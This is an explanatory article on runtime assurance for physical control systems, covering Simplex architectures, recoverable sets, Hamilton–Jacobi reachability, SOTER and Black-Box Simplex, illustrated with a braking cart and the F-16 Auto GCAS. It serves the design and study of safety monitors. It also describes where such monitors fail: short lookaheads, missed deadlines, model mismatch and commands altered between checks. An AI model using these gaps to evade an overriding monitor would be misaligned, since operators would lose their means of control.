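# Choosing a runtime assurance method: lasting safety, optimal switching and the need for a plant model

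## What runtime assurance does and three questions to ask of it

Runtime assurance lets engineers run a physical system under a controller that nobody has verified as safe. A trusted mechanism monitors the system and overrides the controller before an accident becomes unavoidable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) lists uses in road vehicles, walking robots, fighter aircraft, spacecraft and manipulator arms. Much of the current interest comes from neural networks, which often control a machine well, although engineers can prove very little about them. With runtime assurance, the safety proof covers only the trusted mechanism, so it gets no harder as the unverified controller grows more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat it when they change that controller.

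The plant is the physical system being controlled. Its state is a list of quantities, such as position and speed, that is enough to predict what it does next. The unsafe set contains the states the plant must never enter, which can include colliding, leaving a permitted flying area or running out of fuel. The untrusted controller is a high-performance controller whose safety nobody has verified. The backup controller is a simpler one that takes over to keep the plant safe. A switching rule determines which controller acts at each step.

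### The F-16 rescue of May 2016

In May 2016 a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues write that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor radioed the student to recover. The engine was in full afterburner, according to *Point of recovery*, a U.S. Air Force caption to the declassified footage. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the pilot describes waking to the word "recover" and starting to pull up, but the system had already acted by then.

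Here the aircraft is the plant and the pilot is the untrusted controller. The backup controller is a fixed manoeuvre, an abrupt roll to upright followed by a pull of about 5 g until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. An onboard computer continuously predicts the path this manoeuvre would take if it began now, and compares that path, with a buffer, against a terrain profile built from stored elevation data. The switching rule is that the pilot keeps control until the predicted path touches the profile, and then the autopilot takes over.

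The rule is designed to act late. The designers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third, even though the system's purpose is to avoid collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, and then it would protect nobody. To find out how late the system should act, a 1995 study had pilots fly at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that a recovery with less than 1.5 seconds to spare would not count as a nuisance. Engineers call a mechanism "permissive" if it rarely intervenes.

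The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, by Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, gives the count as 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98 percent of fatal F-16 crashes into terrain. That is an excellent record, but it falls short of the guarantee most of the theory aims for, which has no exceptions as long as its assumptions hold.

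### From Simplex to learned controllers

In software, the idea goes back to the problem of replacing a control program without stopping the machinery it runs. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presented Simplex as a way to do this and demonstrated it on a chemical vapour deposition process from semiconductor manufacturing. Lui Sha, a co-author, generalised the idea in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Sha, describes the result as combining two algorithms to keep the safety of one and gain the features of the other.

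Neural networks fitted the untrusted role well. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) traces the development of Simplex into the Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues, which pairs a neural network with a verified baseline controller, and then into a distributed version in which each of several agents runs its own safety mechanism. The distributed case is harder because safety depends on how the agents interact as well as on each decision. In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) counted more than 200 papers on runtime assurance published since 2020. The standards body ASTM has published a Simplex-based standard for using runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft.

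*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, October 2026) applies a Simplex design to a path-following robot whose controller learned by imitating demonstrations. The switching decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, under a tenth of the control period. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026) proposes the same arrangement for whole chains of perception, reasoning and planning that use large language or vision models. Under this proposal, such a chain may influence the machine only while a monitor confirms that the conditions for trusting it still hold.

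### A cart approaching a wall

A cart moving along a straight track towards a wall illustrates the definitions. Its state is the gap d to the wall in metres and its speed v towards the wall in metres per second. A controller commands an acceleration from −5 m/s² (full braking) to +5 m/s². Where commands come in steps, each step lasts 0.1 seconds. The unsafe set is d < 0, so a cart that stops exactly at the wall is safe. Under full braking, the cart travels v²/(2 × 5) = v²/10 metres before stopping, which is 10 m from a speed of 10 m/s and 40 m from 20 m/s.

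If the cart is 8 m from the wall and moving towards it at 10 m/s, it is outside the unsafe set because it has not hit anything, but it will crash at about 4.5 m/s even under full braking. A safety test must therefore check more than whether the plant is currently outside the unsafe set. A stronger test uses the largest safe set, which contains all states from which at least one available sequence of actions keeps the plant safe forever. For the cart, these are the states with d ≥ v²/10 while it moves towards the wall, and with d ≥ 0 when it stands still or rolls away. The largest safe set is also called the "viability kernel" or "maximal safe set". It depends on the plant and the limits of its actuators, not on any particular controller.

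A recoverable set depends on the backup controller. Miller and colleagues define it as a set of safe states from which one step under that controller always leads to a state in the set. Applying this condition at every step shows that the controller keeps the plant in the set forever.

Suppose the cart carries standing passengers, so its backup controller brakes at only 2.5 m/s². It needs v²/5 metres to stop, or 20 m from a speed of 10 m/s. At that speed and 15 m from the wall, the cart is in the largest safe set, because full braking would stop it with 5 m to spare. But it is outside every recoverable set of this backup controller, under which it would hit the wall at 5 m/s. A rule that relies on this controller therefore has to step in 20 m from the wall, although full braking could start as late as 10 m. With a backup controller that brakes at the full 5 m/s², the largest recoverable set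 and the largest safe set are the same.

A recoverable set is usually easy to find. For example, the states in which the cart stands still in front of the wall form one, since braking keeps it there. But this set is too small to be useful, because the cart can't move without leaving it. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) remark in *The Safety Filter* that customers might return a robot that stays safe by never moving. The largest safe set would be ideal, but the computation needed to find it on a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables. For larger plants, designers mostly settle for a smaller set and accept earlier interventions.

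### Replacing a command or altering it

A safety filter is any mechanism that passes safe commands through and replaces or alters unsafe ones. The most permissive filter intervenes only when a command would take the plant out of the largest safe set. How it replaces or alters that command is a separate choice.

If the cart is moving at 10 m/s with 11 m to go and the untrusted controller commands +5 m/s², one step later it would be moving at 10.5 m/s with 9.975 m left. It would then need 11.025 m to stop, so the filter must block the command. A filter that switches controllers uses the backup controller for that step, which brakes at −5 m/s². A filter that alters commands applies the safe command nearest to +5, which here is 0. After coasting for one step, the cart is exactly 10 m from the wall at 10 m/s. It needs all 10 m to stop, so the only safe command from there on is full braking until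 it stops at the wall two seconds later.

Hobbs and colleagues associate switching with chatter, a rapid alternation between the two controllers that wears out actuators and jolts passengers, and they recommend altering commands for smoother behaviour. Jäger and colleagues, by contrast, attribute chatter to the filters that alter commands, because small fluctuations near the boundary turn the safety constraint on and off. Both can happen, so choosing one kind of filter over the other does not guarantee smooth behaviour. A switching rule can reduce chatter by keeping the backup controller active until a release condition is met, as Auto GCAS does until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

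Another way to alter commands is blending, in which the filter takes a weighted average of the two controllers' commands and shifts the weight towards the backup as danger approaches. Blending gives smooth commands but makes safety hard to prove, because the two commands can cancel out. For example, an equal blend of +5 and −5 is zero, which means no braking. Zheng and colleagues suggest altering single commands for local problems and switching fully to the backup when the assumptions behind the untrusted controller fail.

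### Three questions

One question is whether safety holds for unbounded time, meaning that from a stated set of starting states, the plant never enters the unsafe set, whatever the untrusted controller commands. Many methods check this by computing a reachable set, which holds all the states the plant can reach from given starting states, within a stated time or without limit. Checking only the next few seconds is not enough, because the plant may end them in a position like that of the cart at 8 m. The check must also show that the plant ends in states already known to be permanently safe.

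Any such answer also depends on assumptions about disturbances. A robust guarantee covers every disturbance within stated bounds, while a probabilistic one allows failure with some small probability. If a wet track cuts the cart's braking from 5 to 4 m/s², its stopping distance from 10 m/s rises from 10 m to 12.5 m. A filter that still assumes 10 m will let the cart crash, even though its safety proof is correct for a dry track.

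Does the method optimise anything besides safety? "Optimal" has several meanings in this literature. It can mean the smallest change to the present command, which is the sense in which the filter that chose 0 for the cart was optimal. It can mean the fewest interventions over a run, which Miller and colleagues measure as the share of time that the untrusted controller is in charge. It can also mean the highest long-run reward, where the designer assigns a number to each pair of state and action and the rule maximises the sum over the run, with later steps counting for less.

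These aims can conflict. Choosing 0 at 11 m was the smallest change available to the cart, but it committed the passengers to two seconds of full braking. A reward that penalised hard braking would favour slowing down gently from 20 m out. Long-run reward is the most general of the three meanings, since awarding one point for every step under the untrusted controller results in something close to the fewest interventions. It also leaves the most to the designer, who has to decide what to reward.

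Does the method need a model of the plant? An analytical model consists of explicit equations or transition rules, like those behind v²/10. "Model-free" can mean that a method needs no equations for the plant, no equations for the controllers, or neither equations nor a simulator. Most filters need no equations for the untrusted controller because they use only its commands. The backup controller can also be a black box if the mechanism checks each recovery path before relying on it, but that check requires a way to predict the plant's behavior.

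Hsu and colleagues similarly distinguish between learning methods that need explicit dynamics and those that need only the physical system or a simulator from which to collect sequences of states and commands. An engineer without equations for the cart could find its stopping distance by simulating it at many speeds. Without a simulator, the engineer would have to test the real cart, which might hit the wall in some tests.

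### The 2023 classification

Miller and colleagues sorted six methods by these properties. Black-box Simplex is a version of Simplex that checks command sequences while the plant runs, so the backup controller needs no prior verification. Sandboxing confines a controller of unknown behaviour within a computed boundary. SOTER is a programming framework for safe robots. Active set invariance filtering alters commands using a control barrier function. This function of the state is non-negative on a safe set, and limiting how fast it can decrease keeps the plant inside that set. Shielding, in the sense used here, computes a filter by solving a game between the controller and its environment on a finite model. Miller and colleagues' own method, Optimal RTA, learns a switching rule by reinforcement learning (trial and error for reward), with a large penalty for unsafe states.

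They call a method "safe" if it guarantees unbounded-time safety of the whole system, "optimal" if it can produce switching rules that maximise objectives other than safety, and "model-free" if it needs no analytical models of the plant and the controllers.

| Method | Decision technique | Safe | Optimal | Model-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box Simplex | Reachability | Yes* | No | No |
| Sandboxing | Reachability | No | No | No |
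| SOTER | Reachability | Yes | No | No |
| Active set invariance filtering | Control barrier functions | Yes | No | No |
| Optimal RTA | Reward shaping, reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shielding | Game solving | Yes | Yes | No |

*Not guaranteed in general, but assured if all the safe states form a recoverable set for the backup controller.

These entries are one team's judgements of its own method and competing methods, and several depend on the definitions used. Active set invariance filtering solves an optimisation problem at every step but has a "No" for optimality, because staying close to the present command does not count as an additional objective. Sandboxing has a "No" for safety on the assumption that it switches only when the untrusted controller's reachable set intersects the unsafe set. That entry is wrong if the method tests for a recoverable set instead.

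The "Yes" for the optimality of shielding is conditional, since Miller and colleagues note that a shield added after training does not guarantee the best reward. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning Under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reaches a compatible result. It shows that safety and performance separate completely, and recommends training and deploying with the most permissive filter available.

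The only row with three unqualified "Yes" entries describes the method of the team that drew up the table. The method's safety proof applies to a switching rule that is optimal for the penalised reward, and a learning algorithm may not find one. "Model-free" in that row means only that the method doesn't need equations for the plant, since the team trained its rules in simulation.

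## Deciding when to switch by computing reachable states

Engineers often use a switching rule that does not guarantee safety. Under this rule, the system predicts which states the plant could reach in the next few moments and switches to the backup controller if any of them is unsafe.

### Why a short lookahead fails

Miller and colleagues demonstrate the problem using a plant with three states: a start state, a middle state and an unsafe state. In the start state, the backup controller keeps the plant where it is, while the untrusted controller moves it to the middle state. From there, either controller takes it to the unsafe state. A rule that checks one step ahead lets the untrusted controller act in the start state, because the middle state is not itself unsafe. The plant then cannot avoid the unsafe state. Checking two steps ahead would keep this plant safe, but not one with two middle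 states in a row. Any fixed lookahead fails if the chain of middle states is long enough.

The cart fails in the same way. Suppose it rolls towards the wall at 10 m/s and the rule checks whether any commands could make it hit the wall within 0.5 seconds. Under full acceleration it would cover 5.6 m in that time, so the untrusted controller stays in charge until the wall is 5.6 m away. The backup controller then brakes at 5 m/s², but the cart needs 10 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 6.6 m/s. Anyone reading a log of the crash would see the switch happen where the designer intended, followed by 0.7 seconds of full braking.

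A longer lookahead can save the cart, because the cart can always stop if it has enough room. With a top speed of 20 m/s, checking 2.1 seconds ahead is enough at every speed. But a lookahead long enough for the top speed is far too cautious at lower speeds. At 10 m/s, the rule would switch controllers 32 m from the wall, although full braking needs only 10 m. It would also prevent a stationary cart from being handed to the untrusted controller anywhere within 11 m of the wall.

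### Switching at the edge of a recoverable set

The remedy is to check whether the next state is in a recoverable set R of the backup controller, instead of whether it is in the unsafe set. If the untrusted controller's command would take the plant to a state in R, the plant executes the command. Otherwise, the backup controller controls the plant for that step.

Miller and colleagues prove by induction that this rule is safe for unbounded time. Suppose the plant starts in R and is still there at some later step. If the untrusted controller acts, the next state is in R because the rule requires checking this first. If the backup controller acts, the next state is in R by the definition of a recoverable set. The plant therefore stays in R at every step, and since R contains no unsafe states, it never enters the unsafe set.

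The proof uses a lookahead of only one step and assumes nothing about how the untrusted controller chooses its commands. It does assume that the plant starts in R, that the prediction of the next state is correct, and that the rule runs at every step.

For the cart with full braking, R contains the states in which the gap is at least the stopping distance, v²/10. One step of full braking reduces the gap and the stopping distance by the same amount, so the cart keeps the same margin. At 10 m/s, the rule blocks full acceleration when the gap is less than 12.05 m and coasting when it is less than 11 m. With the gentler backup controller, which brakes at 2.5 m/s², these distances rise to 23.1 m and 21 m.

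The union of two recoverable sets of the same backup controller is also recoverable, so each backup controller has a single largest recoverable set. Even switching based on this set can block commands that would have done no harm.

### Computing the set in advance

Designers usually compute the recoverable set backwards from the unsafe set. They mark the unsafe states, then mark every state from which one step under the backup controller leads to a marked state, and repeat until there are no new states to mark. The unmarked states form the largest recoverable set. This calculation needs a model of the plant.

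The calculation also has to run until it stops finding new states. For a cart at 10 m/s under full braking, one second's worth of backward steps marks all gaps below 7.5 m as unsafe. Two seconds' worth marks all gaps below 10 m, and further steps add nothing at that speed because the cart has stopped. Ending the calculation after one second would give the designer only a one-second lookahead, so the cart could get as close as 7.5 m before braking and would hit the wall at 5 m/s.

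Hamilton–Jacobi reachability extends the method from one backup controller to every command the plant can execute, so it finds the largest safe set. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a game in which the controller acts to keep the plant out of the unsafe set and a disturbance acts to push it in. The disturbance can represent wind, modelling errors or another vehicle. The method replaces the game's yes-or-no outcome with a number, which is easier to compute with.

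The designer first chooses a function g(x) that is negative in the unsafe set and non-negative elsewhere. For the cart, the gap d will do. Let f(x, u, w) be the next state after state x, command u and disturbance w. In the discrete-time form that Hsu and colleagues give, the calculation starts at the end of a horizon of H steps with V_H(x) = g(x) and works backwards:

V_k(x) = min { g(x), max over u of min over w of V_{k+1}(f(x, u, w)) }

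The value V_k(x) is the smallest margin from step k onwards if the controller acts optimally against the worst possible disturbance. As the horizon grows, the values converge to a function V(x), and the states where V(x) ≥ 0 form the largest safe set. In continuous time the recursion becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation, which computers solve approximately on a grid of states.

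For a cart moving towards the wall without disturbances, V = d − v²/10, where d is the gap and v is the speed. The cart needs 10 m to stop from 10 m/s, so V is 5 at a gap of 15 m and −2 at a gap of 8 m. The safety filter passes a command if V remains non-negative in the next state under every allowed disturbance. Otherwise, it applies the command with the highest worst-case V. This is the most permissive filter possible for the model.

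The order of "max" and "min" in the formula matters because it lets the disturbance depend on each command, which gives the disturbance an advantage. As Bansal and colleagues explain, this is because the guarantee has to cover whichever possible disturbance is worst for the chosen command, not because the wind reacts to the controller.

If patches of water can make the cart's full braking vary between 4 and 5 m/s², V becomes d − v²/8. The filter then keeps 12.5 m clear at 10 m/s, and the cart is safe for every pattern of wet and dry patches. On ice that allowed only 3.5 m/s², the cart would still crash, and a log would show that the filter switched at the computed boundary but the cart then braked below the model's minimum of 4 m/s².

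The method's drawback is the size of the grid. A grid with 31 points per state variable has about 920,000 points for four variables and almost 890 million for six. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) still describes grid methods as typically accurate below six variables and intractable above that. Neural networks can approximate V for much larger problems, up to 80 variables in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026), but the result is harder to certify.

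Faster hardware has greatly shortened the computation for small problems. Engineers used to spend minutes to hours computing the set once, and the plant then used the stored result. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solve a standard three-variable collision-avoidance problem in 9 milliseconds on a workstation graphics processor, and a four-variable one on a grid of about a million cells in 16 milliseconds. On a small processor board of the kind robots carry, they solve the three-variable problem 66 times a second on a coarser grid.

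This speed lets a robot recompute its safe set when conditions change. Weekly and Bayen point out that a stored set gives an outdated guarantee once the wind, obstacles or dynamics differ from those used to compute it. Recomputing helps only if the robot notices the change. A cart, for example, would have to measure or estimate the friction of the track.

### SOTER and the return of control

A switching rule must also specify when to return control to the untrusted controller. Switching back too early can cause chatter, and switching back too late loses performance. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) presents a programming framework for robots that handles switching in both directions.

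SOTER defines a safe region and a smaller inner region. Every Δ seconds, a decision module checks whether any possible commands could take the plant out of the safe region within 2Δ. If so, it switches to the backup controller. It returns control once the plant is in the inner region. The check covers 2Δ because the module may not run again for Δ seconds, and the backup controller must get a chance to act before the plant can leave the safe region.

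The safety proof and the return of control depend on four conditions:

- The decision module runs every Δ seconds, and both controllers run at least that often.
- Under the backup controller, the plant never leaves the safe region.
- From anywhere in the safe region, the backup controller eventually brings the plant into the inner region and keeps it there for at least Δ.
- From the inner region, no commands can take the plant out of the safe region within 2Δ.

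The condition on the backup controller makes the safe region a recoverable set. For the cart, d ≥ v²/10 would qualify as a safe region, but d ≥ 0 would not. Desai and colleagues then prove safety much as in the induction above. The system cannot leave the safe region under the untrusted controller before the decision module runs again, and once the backup controller is in charge, the system stays inside forever.

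With Δ = 0.1 seconds, the SOTER rule switches a cart moving at 10 m/s to the backup controller when the gap falls below 14.2 m. The rule that checks a known command allows full acceleration down to a gap of 12.05 m. The SOTER rule needs about 2 m more because it allows for any command and for a second interval of Δ before the backup controller acts.

The choice of inner region determines how smoothly the cart moves. If the designer makes the region as large as the conditions allow, a cart at 10 m/s and 14.1 m from the wall triggers the backup controller, brakes for a single step and re-enters the inner region. The untrusted controller can immediately accelerate again, and the passengers feel a series of jerks. If the inner region also requires a speed of 5 m/s or less, the backup controller brakes for a full second before it returns control.

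The opposite problem is a cart that never leaves backup control. A cart that has stopped 15 cm from the wall is safe, but it is outside the inner region because full acceleration for 0.2 seconds would leave it too little room to stop. A backup controller that can only brake will hold it there indefinitely. This violates the condition that the backup controller must eventually bring the cart into the inner region, so the designer has to make the controller reverse the cart away from the wall. Safety does not depend on that condition, so a system can have a correct safety proof and still get stuck.

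The same framework can protect quantities other than position. In a drone surveillance system, Desai and colleagues used one module to prevent crashes from an empty battery. Its backup controller lands the drone. The module switches to this controller when the charge, minus the most the drone could use in 2Δ, is no longer enough to land from the drone's greatest height. It switches back only when the charge is above 85 percent.

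The drone took 10 seconds on average to complete a short tour under the untrusted controller alone, but it could hit obstacles. It took 14 seconds with SOTER and 24 seconds under the backup controller alone. The team also simulated 104 hours of flight over about 1,500 km. The untrusted controllers were in control more than 96 percent of the time, and backup controllers took over 109 times to avoid a possible failure.

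The simulated drone nevertheless crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours. In every case the decision module had ordered the switch, but the computer did not run the backup controller in time. This delay broke the proof's timing condition, so the crashes don't contradict the proof. Desai and colleagues expect that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, would prevent such crashes. To diagnose one, an operator needs to log both when the module ordered the switch and when the backup controller's first command reached the motors.

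Several modules on one robot can also require different actions. *SOTER on ROS* (Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues, 2020) describes two delivery robots with monitors for collisions, permitted areas and battery charge. The programmers had to rank these by hand, with collisions first and the battery last. A robot following a higher-ranked monitor may not do what a lower-ranked one requires, so separate proofs for the monitors do not establish that the combination is safe.

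### Checking reachable states while the plant runs

A check at run time can be much less conservative than a set computed in advance, because it has to cover only the plant's present situation rather than every situation that might arise. However, it must finish before the next command is due.

Hsu and colleagues describe the general form of a check that gives unbounded-time safety. The computer predicts all states the plant could reach if the proposed command went ahead and the backup controller then took over. The command passes if these states avoid the unsafe set and eventually all lie in a small set already known to be safe. For the cart, this small set could be the states in which it stands still.

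In *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design*, Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2015) proved that a combination of advance and run-time computation is safe. They tested it on an inverted pendulum, a rod balanced upright on a moving base, with limited motor force. The pendulum could operate in a region 227 percent larger than with an earlier method.

Some systems that use reachable sets make only part of the full check. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that protected a one-tenth-scale self-driving racing car. The program predicts the car's reachable set under the current steering command for a short time and switches to the backup controller if this set touches an obstacle, the track boundary or the predicted path of another car. It assumes that the other cars keep their speed and direction. The check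 does not establish that the backup controller can still avoid a collision after the switch. The paper therefore defines safety over a finite time only, and the counterexample of the cart at 5.6 m applies to its rule.

The program represents reachable states as boxes, each giving a range for every state variable. It first divides the whole prediction into ten time steps, then keeps halving the step length and repeating the calculation for as long as time allows. Each pass gives an over-approximation, a set that contains all the states the plant could reach and possibly some that it could not. Those extra states mean that an "unsafe" result may be a false alarm, but a "safe" result is reliable within the model and the time covered.

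Boxes cause false alarms because the true set of reachable states is usually tilted or curved, so a box around it also includes states the system can't reach. The next step treats those states as reachable too, and the error grows. Engineers call this the wrapping effect. It causes interventions when there is no real danger. The racing car returns control after 30 consecutive safe checks at 20 checks a second, so each false alarm keeps it under the backup controller for at least 1.5 seconds.

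Missed deadlines are harder to tolerate. Musau and colleagues ran their program on ordinary Linux and fitted in as many passes as possible, accepting that it might occasionally finish late. At 10 m/s the cart moves 1 m during each 0.1-second step, so one late answer can use up the whole safety margin. Lübke and Schupp (2021), in *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design*, addressed this by setting the precision of the calculation according to the time left. On a small industrial microprocessor, they could guarantee an answer within 32.861 milliseconds at the lowest precision, which is fast enough for the cart but too slow for a machine that needs a new command every 10 milliseconds.

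### Black-Box Simplex and its stored escape plan

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) solves the deadline problem by always keeping a verified escape plan in memory. The plan is a sequence of commands, the last of which repeats forever. A sequence is permanently safe if following it keeps the plant out of the unsafe set forever under every allowed disturbance.

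Each control step proceeds as follows:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller builds a sequence that begins with this command and continues with its own commands for reaching safety.
3. A checker tests whether the sequence is permanently safe. If it is, the sequence replaces the stored one. Otherwise the stored one remains.
4. The system applies the first command of the stored sequence and deletes it, unless it is the only one left.
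5. The plant moves to its next state, and the process repeats.

Suppose the cart is 13 m from the wall at 10 m/s and the untrusted controller proposes full acceleration. The backup controller adds 21 steps of full braking and a final command of zero. The checker finds that the cart would reach 10.5 m/s with 11.975 m left and then need 11.025 m to stop, so it accepts the sequence. The cart accelerates for one step, and the braking commands remain in memory.

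At the next step the untrusted controller proposes full acceleration again. This would take the cart to 11 m/s with 10.9 m left, but the cart would need 12.1 m to stop. The checker rejects the new sequence, and the cart applies the first stored braking command. It would do the same if the backup controller had crashed or the checker had run out of time. A missed deadline therefore leads to an unnecessary intervention at worst, provided the stored command still reaches the brakes on time.

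By the safety theorem, the plant is safe whatever the two controllers do, provided that the system starts with a permanently safe sequence and the checker never accepts a sequence that isn't permanently safe. The proof is also by induction. If the stored sequence is permanently safe now, either it stays in place or another permanently safe sequence replaces it. After the system applies the first command, the rest of the sequence is permanently safe from the next state.

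A checker that rejected everything would satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues add a second theorem on transparency, meaning that the untrusted controller keeps full control when it behaves well. This theorem assumes that each of the untrusted controller's commands leaves a permanently safe sequence available, that the backup controller finds such a sequence whenever one exists, and that the checker accepts every permanently safe sequence. Real systems rarely meet the last two conditions in full. If the cart's backup controller proposed only gentle braking, the checker would reject full acceleration at 13 m even though hard braking could still stop the cart.

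A stored sequence also does not respond to disturbances while it runs. On a track where full braking gives between 4 and 5 m/s², 21 braking steps might leave the cart rolling at 2.1 m/s, and the final command of zero would then let it roll into the wall. A correct checker rejects this sequence, so the backup controller has to add more braking. For a plant that needs constant correction, such as an inverted pendulum, there may be no fixed list of commands that works. Mehmood and colleagues suggest ending the sequence in a region where a simple stabilising controller can take over.

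#### Robots and F-16s crossing a circle

In one of their two simulation studies, robots on the edge of a circle had to reach the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 units apart. The team weakened both controllers by limiting their computing effort. With seven robots, the backup controller proposed intersecting paths at the eleventh step, and the stored sequence brought the robots to safety. With 12 robots, the checker rejected ten proposals. All the robots arrived, and the smallest separation was 1.724 units.

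Computing the reachable set for seven robots, with 28 state variables in total, took about 1.5 milliseconds with uncertain sensor readings and 2 milliseconds with disturbances. The equations of motion were linear, which greatly reduces the computation needed.

The checker in this study fell short of the theorem's requirements. It accepted a sequence if the robots stayed far enough apart while the sequence ran and if the straight paths they would follow afterwards did not cross. The second test is not sufficient, because if one robot passes just behind another that is barely moving, their paths don't cross but the robots can still come closer than 1.7 units. The backup controller pushed the robots outwards from the centre, which makes this unlikely, but the theorem requires a test that works for every sequence.

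The other study used F-16 models with 16 state variables each. The untrusted controller flew every aircraft straight across a circle, and the backup controller was a set of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for pairs of unmanned aircraft. The initial stored sequence had all the aircraft fly in clockwise circles forever. A proposed sequence had to end with the aircraft nearly level and moving apart for several seconds. This is a sounder test, because two aircraft flying straight at constant speed keep moving apart once they start.

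| Aircraft | Closest approach, original avoidance system | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Unsafe | 1,500.5 ft |

Black-Box Simplex kept the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart, as required, in all three cases. With three aircraft, the original system let them come well within 500 feet of each other, which counts as a near mid-air collision. With four, both systems were safe, but Black-Box Simplex changed the planned courses much less. The 15 aircraft ended up flying in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

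These results come from a simulation without wind or sensor errors, either of which would eliminate a margin of half a foot. Computing time is another obstacle. The team's laptop could simulate one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. Simulating 15 aircraft one after another, it could predict about seven seconds of flight for each in a two-second decision interval, but crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. Without faster code or more processors, a live system would fall back on its stored sequence most of the time.

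#### The asterisk in the 2023 table

Miller and colleagues made their "Yes" for the safety of Black-Box Simplex conditional on all safe states forming a recoverable set for the backup controller. The theorem does not include this condition, and the cart shows that it is unnecessary. A cart at 10 m/s and 8 m from the wall counts as safe, but no backup controller can save it, so the safe states do not form a recoverable set. Black-Box Simplex still protects the cart because the checker never accepts a sequence that leads to such a state.

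The note would fit a version that checks only a limited number of steps and ignores what happens afterwards. For the published method, the table entry should be "Yes", provided the checker is correct and the system starts with a permanently safe sequence. The "No" for "model-free" is right, since the checker must be able to predict the plant's behavior.

### Choosing among regions computed in advance

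Jäger and colleagues combine advance computation with knowledge of the present situation in their multi-candidate Simplex design of October 2026. Their robot has to stay within 1 m of a path. Whether the backup controller can bring it back depends on the robot's distance from the path, its heading and the path's curvature. The region of states from which the controller could bring it back for every possible curvature would be small, so they compute a separate region for each narrow range of curvature.

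The computation has two stages. The first finds a small elliptical set of states around the path in which the backup controller reduces the errors whatever the curvature. The second divides the remaining states into cells and predicts where the robot could go from each cell over 3.5 seconds. If all the predicted states stay within 1 m of the path and eventually lie inside the ellipse, the cell becomes part of the region. If not, the program splits the cell and tries the smaller ones. It describes the predicted states with polynomials and error bounds, which follow curved sets more closely than boxes do. The calculation takes about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the backup controller.

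While driving, the robot estimates which curvatures it could meet during a recovery. It allows the untrusted controller's command only if the predicted state is in the stored regions for all of those curvatures. Looking up stored regions is much faster than computing reachable sets, so decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average. The longest of 81,749 measured decisions took 4.13 milliseconds, but a later one could take longer, because this is a measured maximum rather than a derived limit like Lübke and Schupp's.

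The design also uses several backup controllers. In the experiments, one drove at 1 m/s and could recover from more states, while another drove at 1.5 m/s and recovered sooner. The untrusted controller stays in control as long as at least one backup could take over safely. During a recovery, the robot can switch to the faster backup once it is in that controller's region, and the untrusted controller regains control when the robot reaches the ellipse. In simulation, having both backups gave the untrusted controller only slightly more freedom. The robot was on average 0.44 m from the path when the backup took over, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m with only one of them.

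The guarantee depended heavily on the model's accuracy. In 4,000 runs simulated with the same equations used to compute the regions, checking one step ahead was enough to keep the robot within 0.98 m of the path. Under the same rule, the robot strayed up to 3.3 m in a more realistic simulator with slipping wheels, and up to 11.4 m in physical tests. Checking ten steps ahead still let the physical robot stray more than 1 m in two of the nine test conditions. Only checking 15 steps (0.75 seconds) ahead kept it within 1 m in all nine.

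The longer lookahead works here because the rule checks whether the predicted state is in a recoverable region, so looking further ahead adds a margin for delays and slipping. But the team found the necessary length by experiment, and the proof does not cover it. They suggest including wheel slip and motor delays in the advance computation instead. In a final test with a 12-step lookahead, a neural network trained on human driving followed an urban track three times. The robot stayed within 0.42 m of the path and needed an average of one brief intervention per run.

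Long recovery times can be a sign of such a mismatch before the robot breaks its limit. In the simulation with matching equations, no recovery took longer than 4.45 seconds. On the physical robot, recoveries averaged up to 24.5 seconds with the one-step rule. With 15 steps, they still averaged 12.7 seconds in one condition on the tightest curve, although the robot stayed within 0.42 m of the path there.

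## Sandboxing a controller whose behaviour is unknown

The recoverable-set rule and Black-Box Simplex both check a proposed command before the plant executes it. This gives little protection if a software fault or an attack can change the command before the next check.

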